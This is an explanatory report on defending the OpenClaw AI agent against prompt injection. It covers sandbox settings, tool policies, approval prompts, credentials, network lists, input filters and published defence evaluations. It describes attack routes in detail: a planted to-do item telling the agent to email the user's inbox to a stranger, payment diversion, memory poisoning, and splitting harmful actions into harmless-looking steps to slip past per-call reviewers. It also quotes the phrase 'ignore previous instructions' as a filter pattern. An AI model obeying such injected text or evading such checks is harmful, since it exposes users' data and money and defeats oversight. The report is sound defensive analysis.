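The "non-main" mode sandboxes every session except the agent's main one, where the owner's ordinary chats take place. Only the "all" mode covers that session too. Group chats always count as non-main, so "non-main" mode protects the host from people in a group, but not from a web page or file that the owner asks the agent to read in the main session. The minimal example in the June reference uses "non-main", so an operator who copies it may think the agent is confined when its most-used session still runs on the host.

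An operator can also require a sandbox for everyone with a particular role, such as guests on a shared gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend*, this requirement overrides the agent's mode, an administrator cannot lift it for an existing session, and commands fail if the sandbox is unavailable. In sessions without this requirement, an administrator can turn the sandbox off for one chat, and it stays off after a restart. Operators can also permit "elevated" shell commands, which run outside an ordinary sandbox.

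By default, OpenClaw version 2026.2.26 created a separate container for each session, but by version 2026.6.9 all of an agent's sandboxed sessions shared one. Sharing a container saves memory, but later sessions can access anything an earlier one left behind. IBM's testers found this kind of leftover data in one of the commercial products they attacked. Operators who followed older instructions should check the scope setting, especially if several people use one agent.

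**Workspace access.** The default setting, "none", prevents the agent from seeing its normal workspace from the sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *Workspace access*, the agent works in a private folder instead, and OpenClaw copies files people attach to their messages into that folder. Read-only access lets the agent see the workspace but turns off the tools for writing, editing and patching files. Read-write access lets it change the real files on the host.

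For programming, OpenClaw can give a sandboxed session a private copy of a project instead. The copy contains one version of the source code, without the host's Git settings, login helpers or other branches. OpenClaw copies accepted changes back to a separate working folder on the host, and the gateway publishes them, so the GitHub password never enters the sandbox. The user should still read the changes before running the code on the host, where it will have the user's own permissions.

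**Shared folders.** An operator can mount other folders from the host and set access for each one. Mounted folders are writable by default, even if workspace access is limited. OpenClaw refuses to mount the Docker socket, system folders and several folders where programs usually keep keys. It checks each path again after following any links, so a link to a forbidden folder also fails. Mounting a folder outside the workspace requires an extra setting with "dangerously" in its name, but the folders that hold keys stay blocked even with that setting on.

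OpenClaw can use Podman instead of Docker as its sandbox backend. The SSH backend runs tools on another computer, so the network limits depend on how the operator has set up that computer. OpenShell, a separate sandbox manager, handles files in one of two modes. In "mirror" mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace to OpenShell before each command and copies the result back afterwards, so a file the agent damages in the sandbox is also damaged on the host. In "remote" mode, the changes stay in OpenShell. The June reference did not list Podman or Crabbox as backends, so guides from early 2026 leave them out.

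A sandboxed browser needs Docker. It also needs a network, because OpenClaw controls it through a network port. Adding the browser therefore gives the sandbox a way to send data out, even if the shell's container is still offline.

### The to-do file in three configurations

The table applies these settings to the earlier example, in which a stranger adds an item to a shared to-do file asking the agent to email out a summary of the user's recent mail. In this version, the shared folder is inside the workspace, and a program on the host syncs it with the colleagues' computers. The agent has only a shell and file tools, and it uses mail through a command-line program, as in Zhao and colleagues' test. The table assumes that the model obeys the stranger and that the sandbox, when turned on, is in "all" mode. In "non-main" mode, the request would normally run on the host, as in the first column.

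| | Sandbox off | Read-write workspace, no network | No workspace access, no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the injected item can read | Anything the user's account can open, including mail and stored keys | The shared folder, the agent's memory and everything else in the workspace | Files in the private sandbox folder |
| What it can change | The user's files and usually OpenClaw's settings | Everything in the workspace, including memory and standing instructions | Files in the private sandbox folder |
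| What it can send | Email, or data over any connection the shell can open | Nothing over the network, but files in the shared folder reach the stranger | Nothing through the shell |
| Ordinary items the agent can finish | All of them | The status update and the old notes, but not the links | None, unless the user attaches the files |

If the container has read-write access but no network, the stranger's item fails as written because the mail program can't connect to the mail server and its stored password is outside the container.

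But the stranger already has access to the shared folder. A different item could ask the agent to copy its notes about the user into a new file there, and the synchronising program on the host would deliver the file to the stranger. The container's network setting does not affect that program. The item could also add a line to the agent's memory, which would take effect in a later session with more access.

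Without workspace access, the agent can't open the to-do file. If the user attached the file to a message, the injected text would reach the model, but the agent would have little to steal. The model would still have whatever the gateway had put in its context, since a sandbox only confines tool calls.

A better compromise for this task would be to keep workspace access at "none" and mount only the shared folder, read-only. The agent could then read the list and draft the status update in its private folder. It could not archive the old notes or check links, but if it followed the injected item, it could read only documents the stranger could already open and could not write to the shared folder.

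The sandbox stopped the theft by taking away a tool that the user may want. None of these configurations would let the agent answer email. To allow that, the operator would have to give the container a network connection and the mail password, and the attack in the stranger's item would then work again. A proxy that allowed only the mail server wouldn't stop the attack, because it also goes through that server.

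Sandboxing also removes only some of the routes counted earlier for an agent with more tools, which had five entry points, four stores and three outlets, or 60 routes. Suppose a plugin in the gateway handles the mailbox, and the operator lets sandboxed sessions use mail, messaging and chat history. A container with no network and no workspace access removes two stores (files and keys) and one outlet (the shell's connections), which leaves 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 routes. Read-write workspace access restores the file store, though only for files in the workspace, and raises the count to 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. Both remaining outlets go through the gateway, where the container's limits do not apply.

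### Frameworks that isolate from the start

NanoClaw, OpenClaw's much smaller rival, already used containers by default in February 2026, so its users got some isolation without learning about modes and scopes. The container's protection still depends on which folders and accounts the user connects to it.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the whole OpenClaw agent inside an OpenShell sandbox. As of June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), the system folders are read-only and the agent can write only to its own folder, a temporary folder and a device that discards its input. NemoClaw enforces this partly with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process permanently give up access to parts of the file system. The limits are fixed when the sandbox starts, so a misled agent can't loosen them while it runs.

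OpenClaw can also use OpenShell as one of its backends, but then only the tool calls run there. This keeps the gateway's credentials away from the agent's commands, while NemoClaw protects the computer if the gateway itself is compromised. The choice between them depends on which failure worries the operator more.

Neither design makes the model harder to mislead. The attacks in ClawSafety succeeded about as often on NemoClaw as on ordinary OpenClaw. But an attack could count as a success if private data appeared in a draft, so the result is weak evidence about whether NemoClaw would have stopped the data from leaving the machine.

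### Flaws in the sandbox itself

OpenClaw's developers call their sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" in the June reference, but say it substantially limits access to files and processes. In one early flaw, the component that controls the sandboxed browser accepted requests without a login, so an attacker with access to the same machine could list the browser's open tabs and control the browser. Version 2026.2.14 fixed the flaw, according to *CVE-2026-28468* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The security company Cyera disclosed a group of sandbox flaws in 2026 under the name Claw Chain.

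Even with these flaws, the sandbox is worth using, because an agent running on the host already has the access that an attacker would gain by escaping. The flaws are a reason to install updates and to prefer a virtual machine for valuable data.

### Should the sandbox be on by default?

When OpenClaw 2.0 came out, The Register criticised it for leaving the sandbox off by default. The Register also objected that the new store for passwords and keys did not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of its article. More broadly, the summary criticises OpenClaw for relying on its users to make it secure.

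The project responds that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one trusted operator, and that organisations have to configure something stricter. The defaults its developers call conservative mainly concern access to the gateway, and version 2.0 tightened them. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), version 2.0's setup program stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login. UNU's *From laptop to organization* partly agrees with the project, calling the single-user design correct for a personal assistant on the user's own machine but a security failure in an organisation.

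The default also has practical reasons. The standard sandbox requires Docker, which many people don't have, and a container image that some users have to build themselves. Its existing settings give the agent no network access, so it can't install software, and no workspace access, so it can't see the files it is supposed to work on. If OpenClaw turned on the sandbox with these settings for everyone, many new users would find that the assistant could do very little, and some would turn the sandbox off permanently.

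But the trusted-operator argument is weak for an agent that reads email and web pages, because an attacker doesn't need to be an operator to influence it. OpenClaw also has an option between the present default and a container that can do almost nothing. It could run commands by default in a container with a network connection and read-write access to the workspace, but no access to the user's keys or to files elsewhere on the computer. Data in the workspace could still leak, but this default would protect people who never open the settings from some of the worst outcomes. NanoClaw had shown by February that a personal agent could use containers by default.

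OpenClaw users who turn the sandbox on can run `openclaw sandbox explain` to see which settings apply to a given session. It is worth running after every change, because settings for the whole installation, one agent, one role and one chat can all affect the result.

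## What a sandbox leaves open and the controls that cover it

Suppose no command can escape the sandbox. The agent can still send email, spend money from an account, and edit a document that the user shares with colleagues, because the user wants an assistant with these abilities and the operator has granted them.

An injected instruction can misuse all three without leaving the sandbox. The agent can email a summary of the inbox to a stranger with the same tool it would use to send a receipt to the user's brother. It can pay an attacker instead of a shop, or change the bank details in the shared document so that a colleague later pays an invoice into the wrong account. The sandbox lets these calls through because the operator allowed them, even though their purpose is wrong. Two of the attacker's five goals in LivePI, the inbox summary and the cryptocurrency transfer, were of this kind.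 The same harm can happen without an attacker. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may misread a vague request and send information to the wrong person.

### Tool policy

The surest way to prevent misuse of a tool is to remove it. An agent with no mail tool, messaging tool, shell or browser has no obvious way to email the inbox summary, even if a hostile page has completely misled the model.

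OpenClaw's operators remove tools with allow and deny lists. According to OpenClaw's November 2026 documentation, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, and a non-empty allow list blocks every tool not on it. The lists can apply to the whole installation, one agent, one model provider, or only sandboxed sessions. The gateway enforces them in code, so they do not depend on the model's judgement. It enforces read-only sessions the same way. According to OpenClaw's *Policy as code*, it withholds the tools for writing, editing and patching files and refuses shell commands.

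These lists filter tools by name, without checking what a permitted tool does. A shell can also change files, so the developers advise denying a read-only agent shell access as well. An agent allowed to use a mail tool can normally write to anyone.

Shell commands have a separate list of approved programs, which can be more precise. In May 2026, according to OpenClaw, an entry could limit Python to one named script. But a plain entry for Python on the same list still allowed every other script. Programs like Python are risky to approve because they run whatever code they receive. An optional setting, off by default in November, makes the gateway ask for approval when the code is written directly into the command.

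An operator can also undo a tool restriction without noticing, by letting the helper that makes lasting changes for the agent work without approval. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* warns that this can allow changes that lead to code running on the host, such as installing a plugin, even when the agent has no shell or file-editing tools. Operators who deny the shell for safety should therefore also require approval for these changes.

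Different agents can have different tools. In OpenClaw's example, a family agent can only read files in a sandbox, and a public agent can send messages but has no file or shell access. The family agent could not carry out any of the three attacks above. The public agent could still send a false message, but it would have little private data to include.

### The elevated exception

A sandboxed agent sometimes needs to run a command on the host, for example to restart a program. OpenClaw's "elevated" mode allows this for shell commands, but the operator has to enable it and list the people who may use it. The mode cannot give the agent shell access that tool policy denies or override a sandbox that the operator requires for someone's role.

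As of November 2026, OpenClaw's *Elevated mode* describes two active levels. At the "on" level, commands run outside the sandbox under the usual approval rules. The "full" level skips approvals, but only if the host's rules already allow commands without them. In May, "full" skipped approvals for the session unconditionally. An installation with OpenClaw's default settings has no approval prompts, so the difference between the levels matters less there.

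The list of permitted people controls who can turn the mode on, but not which text influences the agent afterwards. If the owner turns it on for a whole session and then asks the agent to read a web page, a command prompted by that page also runs on the host. Turning the mode on for a single message is safer, though that message may still lead the agent to hostile text. Entries on the list can identify people by display name or username. Several of OpenClaw's channel flaws came from trusting names that people could change, so a permanent account identifier is safer.

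### What an approval prompt shows

Approvals let the agent keep a tool while a person checks how it is used. In OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, the operator chooses one of five modes for shell commands on the host:

| Mode | Command on the approved list | Other commands |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allowlist | Runs | Blocked without a prompt |
| Ask | Runs | A person decides |
| Auto | Runs | A model allows or denies the command, or asks a person |
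| Full | Runs | Runs |

An approval covers one particular command. OpenClaw's gateway records the command, the folder it will run in and, where possible, the script it will use. If the script changes after approval, the gateway refuses to run it. This prevents an attacker from showing the user a harmless script and then replacing it. In May, the default was to block the command if nobody was available to answer the approval request.

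These modes govern only shell commands, not messages the agent sends with the messaging tool. An operator who wants to confirm those messages needs another control, such as a plugin that pauses them.

The person also has to understand the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 problem reports. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

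A user could judge a prompt for the inbox summary fairly easily if it showed the full message and an unfamiliar address. A cryptocurrency transfer is harder to judge because a wallet address is a long string of characters that few people would recognise. For the shared document, the user would need to see the old and new bank details side by side and know which were correct.

Some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless to the person approving them, such as reading recent email, saving a summary and copying a file into a shared folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval prompt that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. The conventional prompt it uses for comparison shows neither the earlier actions nor the arguments of the current call. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus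 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the user edit a proposed call as well as approve or reject it. A user could then correct a wrong address without stopping the task.

### Why people accept prompts unread

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would approve about as many if 97 percent of the commands were safe, so the figure does not prove that users are careless.

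A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, which summarised the data behind Anthropic's change, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This account is second-hand, and the tests used a coding agent, so the rates may differ for someone who approves a few payments a week. But the decline within a session supports the usual explanation, approval fatigue, which is that people stop reading prompts after seeing many harmless ones.

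Other people turn the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions the user never considered.

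An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Asking for approval less often should help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, and forbidding some altogether. It also suggests checkpoints that let people undo an agent's changes, so they do not have to catch every problem in advance. Undoing the change would work for the shared document if someone noticed the new bank details in time, but it would not bring back an email and might not bring back a payment.

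A second model can also review most commands. Anthropic made this the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code version 2.1.283, and OpenClaw's "auto" mode is similar. In the test that Hyrax summarised, the reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), and its block rate did not fall during a session. Anthropic reports that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

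This is good evidence that a model can outperform a tired person, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and the model still missed 116 dangerous commands. OpenClaw's reviewer is a different system, so its results may differ. It can approve one low- or medium-risk command at a time. If it denies three commands in a row on the gateway, a person has to decide.

### Limited credentials

A credential determines which requests a service will accept from the agent, regardless of what the model outputs or the framework allows. The read-only calendar account mentioned earlier is an example.

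For email, the operator could give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs. An injected instruction could then expose those messages but not years of personal correspondence. A message from the agent's address would also be less convincing than one from the user's. For payments, the operator could use a prepaid account. Zhao and colleagues similarly limited their possible losses by testing with a real cryptocurrency wallet that held only a small balance.

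Short-lived credentials protect mainly against theft. A stolen access token that expires after ten minutes is useless to an attacker who tries it the next day. Short expiry times do much less against an injected instruction, because the agent already has a valid token and the framework may renew it whenever a task requires.

Operators are also limited to the permissions a service offers. An operator may want an agent to write drafts but not send them, while the mail service offers only one permission that covers both. Even a narrow permission can be misused. An agent allowed to edit only one shared document can still put the wrong bank details in it.

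The main drawback of restricting access is that the operator has to create separate accounts and decide what each one needs. Restricting access was already common advice among OpenClaw users on Reddit. It is worth the effort for any account whose loss would be serious, because the limit still holds when the model, the framework and the person approving the calls have all failed.

### Outbound network lists

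The sandbox's proxy lets the agent's programs contact only the addresses on an outbound network list. If malicious code in an installed package tries to send the user's files to the attacker's server, the connection fails. The chatbot product that IBM's testers attacked had no such limit.

A list of permitted addresses does not control how an agent uses the connections it allows. If the list includes GitHub because the agent needs it, the agent could also upload private data to an attacker's project there. Similarly, an agent with access to a mail server could send the data to almost anyone. The list is therefore most effective for services where only trusted people can receive data, such as a company's internal server.

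It also covers only traffic that passes through the proxy, which leaves out the gateway's own connections to chat services and the model provider.

A short list of allowed websites doesn't suit open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which sites will be useful. Someone who has to add a site every few minutes may end up allowing all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance" because each new ability needs configuring.

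Lists can also fail when operators misunderstand them. In September 2026, one of OpenClaw's programming interfaces could fetch files from web addresses, and OpenClaw treated an empty list of allowed addresses as no list at all. An operator who emptied the list to block every address would have removed the restriction instead. Blocking all fetching required a different setting.

### Input filters

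Input filters search incoming text for signs of an attack before the agent reads it. The simplest look for fixed phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". Others use a model trained to recognise injected instructions, as Anthropic's safeguards for its own products do.

The filter in Zhao and colleagues' defence looks for six kinds of pattern, including attempts to override instructions, claims of false authority, requests to send out secrets, and text hidden in a web page. Each match adds to a score that later checks can use. The researchers describe the rules as simple, with substantial room for improvement.

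A polite line in a to-do list or the false posts in the memory experiments might match none of these patterns. A strict filter also causes trouble for ordinary users, because it may block an article about prompt injection that quotes the filtered phrases.

Fixed filters do badly against attackers who adapt. OpenClaw's developers cite published success rates above 80 percent for adaptive attacks against leading defences. Filters are still useful against mass-produced attacks.

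### Separating the plan from the data

OpenClaw's developers suggest using a separate "reader" agent with few or no tools to summarise untrusted content for the main agent. An instruction in a web page then reaches a model that cannot carry it out. But the summary may repeat the instruction, and the main agent still decides what to do after reading the summary.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter separation, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted content but has no tools and can only return the values the program asks for, such as a date or a product name. Ordinary code then runs the program.

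For the request about the iPad, the plan might be to find the shop's receipt, extract the product name and send it to the brother. A hostile email could make the second model, which reads the email, return the wrong product name, but it could not add a step that searches for passwords because that model does not write the plan.

The values can still be dangerous. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed that address. The plan is correct, but the report would go to the attacker. CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels before every tool call. A rule could block the agent from sending a confidential report to an address taken from notes that outsiders can edit, or require the user's approval first.

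This protection does not rely on either model recognising an attack, but it makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its security guarantees, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84 percent.

The loss would be greater for requests that tell the agent to follow instructions in a document. When the user says "complete the items in my to-do file", the planning model cannot write the steps without knowing the items, and CaMeL does not let it read them. The user would have to list the tasks or approve a new plan for each one. OpenClaw's normal loop is more flexible because the model can change its plan after each result, but this also lets an item written by a stranger change what the agent does next.

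CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing suitable rules for each tool. The guarantees do not cover false information in the agent's answers, such as a summary that repeats a lie from a web page. If the rules require the user's approval too often, approval fatigue returns.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

Zhao and colleagues combined several of these controls in a plugin for OpenClaw and repeated their LivePI attacks against it. The plugin's first layer is the input filter described above. The second layer checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review.

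The second layer considers the tool's name, the call's arguments, the filter's findings and what the agent has done earlier in the session. For instance, after the agent has accessed something sensitive, a later call that could send data out needs approval. This resembles Meta's Rule of Two, with code tracking the dangerous combination. If several rules match a call, the strictest one applies.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, successful attacks fell from 46 of 169 to zero. The group-chat attacks also failed, because the second layer can assess a tool call by what it would do, regardless of how the message was labeled.

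The researchers then ran 123 ordinary tasks, which produced 899 tool calls. The defence sent eight calls to review and blocked one. That is about one interruption every 14 tasks, few enough for a person to read each prompt carefully. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate might be higher elsewhere, because many of the tools in these tasks fell outside their special rules. One of those rules sends calls that read, search or send email to review, so someone whose agent manages a busy mailbox might see prompts all day. The results also do not show whether the agent completed the tasks as well as before.

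The zero does not show that the defence would stop other attacks, because Zhao and colleagues added seven rules for the environment they were testing, and these closely match the attacker's goals in LivePI, such as transferring cryptocurrency or turning off the firewall. The rules cover cryptocurrency wallets, firewalls, email, sensitive documents, credentials, external sharing and system settings. An instruction to cancel the user's appointments, or to order goods from a shop where the browser is logged in, might not match any of them.

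A fairer test would fix the rules first, then have other people choose new goals and try to get past the rules. Zhao and colleagues say they targeted the defence at LivePI's attacks and don't claim that it protects against attacks in general. They also tested it with only one model.

The zero result counts attacks held for human review as stopped, on the assumption that the reviewer would refuse them. A reviewer is more likely to do so with one prompt every 14 tasks than with hundreds per session, but no people took part in this test.

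### A human-approval layer with general rules

Shan and colleagues tested a defence with more general rules. Their layer also examines each tool call before OpenClaw runs it. It lets known safe commands through, looks for signs of harmful intent, compares the call with a library of risky patterns, and checks whether high-risk tools are running in a sandbox. Depending on the result, it allows the call, blocks it or asks a person to approve it. If nobody responds, it blocks the call.

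The researchers tested each of six models on 47 attack scenarios, with and without the layer. The scenarios include disguised commands, instructions hidden in files, attempts to leave the agent's permitted folder, harmful packages, endless tasks and requests for administrator rights. In some, the harmful request comes directly from the user's side of the conversation, so the test covers more than indirect injection.

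| Model | Attacks stopped without the layer | Further attacks stopped by the layer | Attacks stopped in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 4 of 47 | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 2 of 47 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 48.9% | 8 of 47 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 2 of 47 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 1 of 47 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 1 of 47 | 19.1% |

Claude itself stopped most of the attacks counted in its 91.5 percent total, without help from the layer. Across all six models, 156 of the 282 attacks succeeded without the layer, and adding it stopped only 18 of those 156, or about 12 percent. The layer helped least with the models that were most vulnerable without it.

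The layer judges each call separately, which explains some of the failures. An attacker can have the agent create a file, decode its contents and run the result in three steps that each look harmless. A link inside the permitted folder can also lead to a file outside it, and the tool call shows only the link. On average, the agents stopped only 17 percent of the attempts to leave the permitted folder. The folder limit was a rule about where the agent should work, not a container, so Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines.

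The list of safe commands may also be too broad. It includes the usual command for running a JavaScript project's tests, which runs whatever code the project's author has put there.

Like Zhao and colleagues, these researchers did not test how real people respond to the prompts. They leave that and the effect on ordinary tasks to future work. They ran the layer at its strictest setting, which requires approval even for medium-risk calls, so it might interrupt users often.

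LivePI's defence stopped every attack that had got past the model, while Shan and colleagues' layer stopped about an eighth of such attacks. The two sets of attacks differed too much to show which design is better, but we would expect a gap like this because LivePI's rules were written for five known goals, while Shan and colleagues' general patterns faced 47 varied scenarios. An operator who installs either defence should expect it to miss some attacks.

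### Which harms each control covers

The table applies when the operator has set up each control correctly. "Stops" means the control prevents the harm even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

| Control | Stops | Reduces | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and networks outside its limits | Damage from malicious code and mistaken commands | Misuse of the tools and data it allows |
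| Tool policy | Use of a removed tool, if no other tool can do the same job | The number of ways to steal data or cause damage | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Approval by a person | Calls that the person refuses | Theft, unwanted payments and mistakes, but less so as prompts become frequent | Calls that need no approval |
| Review by a second model | Calls that the model refuses | Dangerous commands, including those a tired person would accept | Calls outside its review |
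| Limited credentials | Actions the account has no right to take, and spending above its balance | The value of a stolen login | Misuse within the account's rights |
| Outbound network list | Connections from the sandbox to unlisted addresses | Theft by malicious code or through web requests | Theft through permitted services or the gateway, and damage to local files |
| Input filter | Nothing reliably | Familiar injected instructions | Malicious code in packages and the agent's own mistakes |
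| Separation of plan and data | New steps added by untrusted text, and data transfers that its rules forbid | Harm from altered values, such as a changed address | False information in answers, and mistakes in the original plan |
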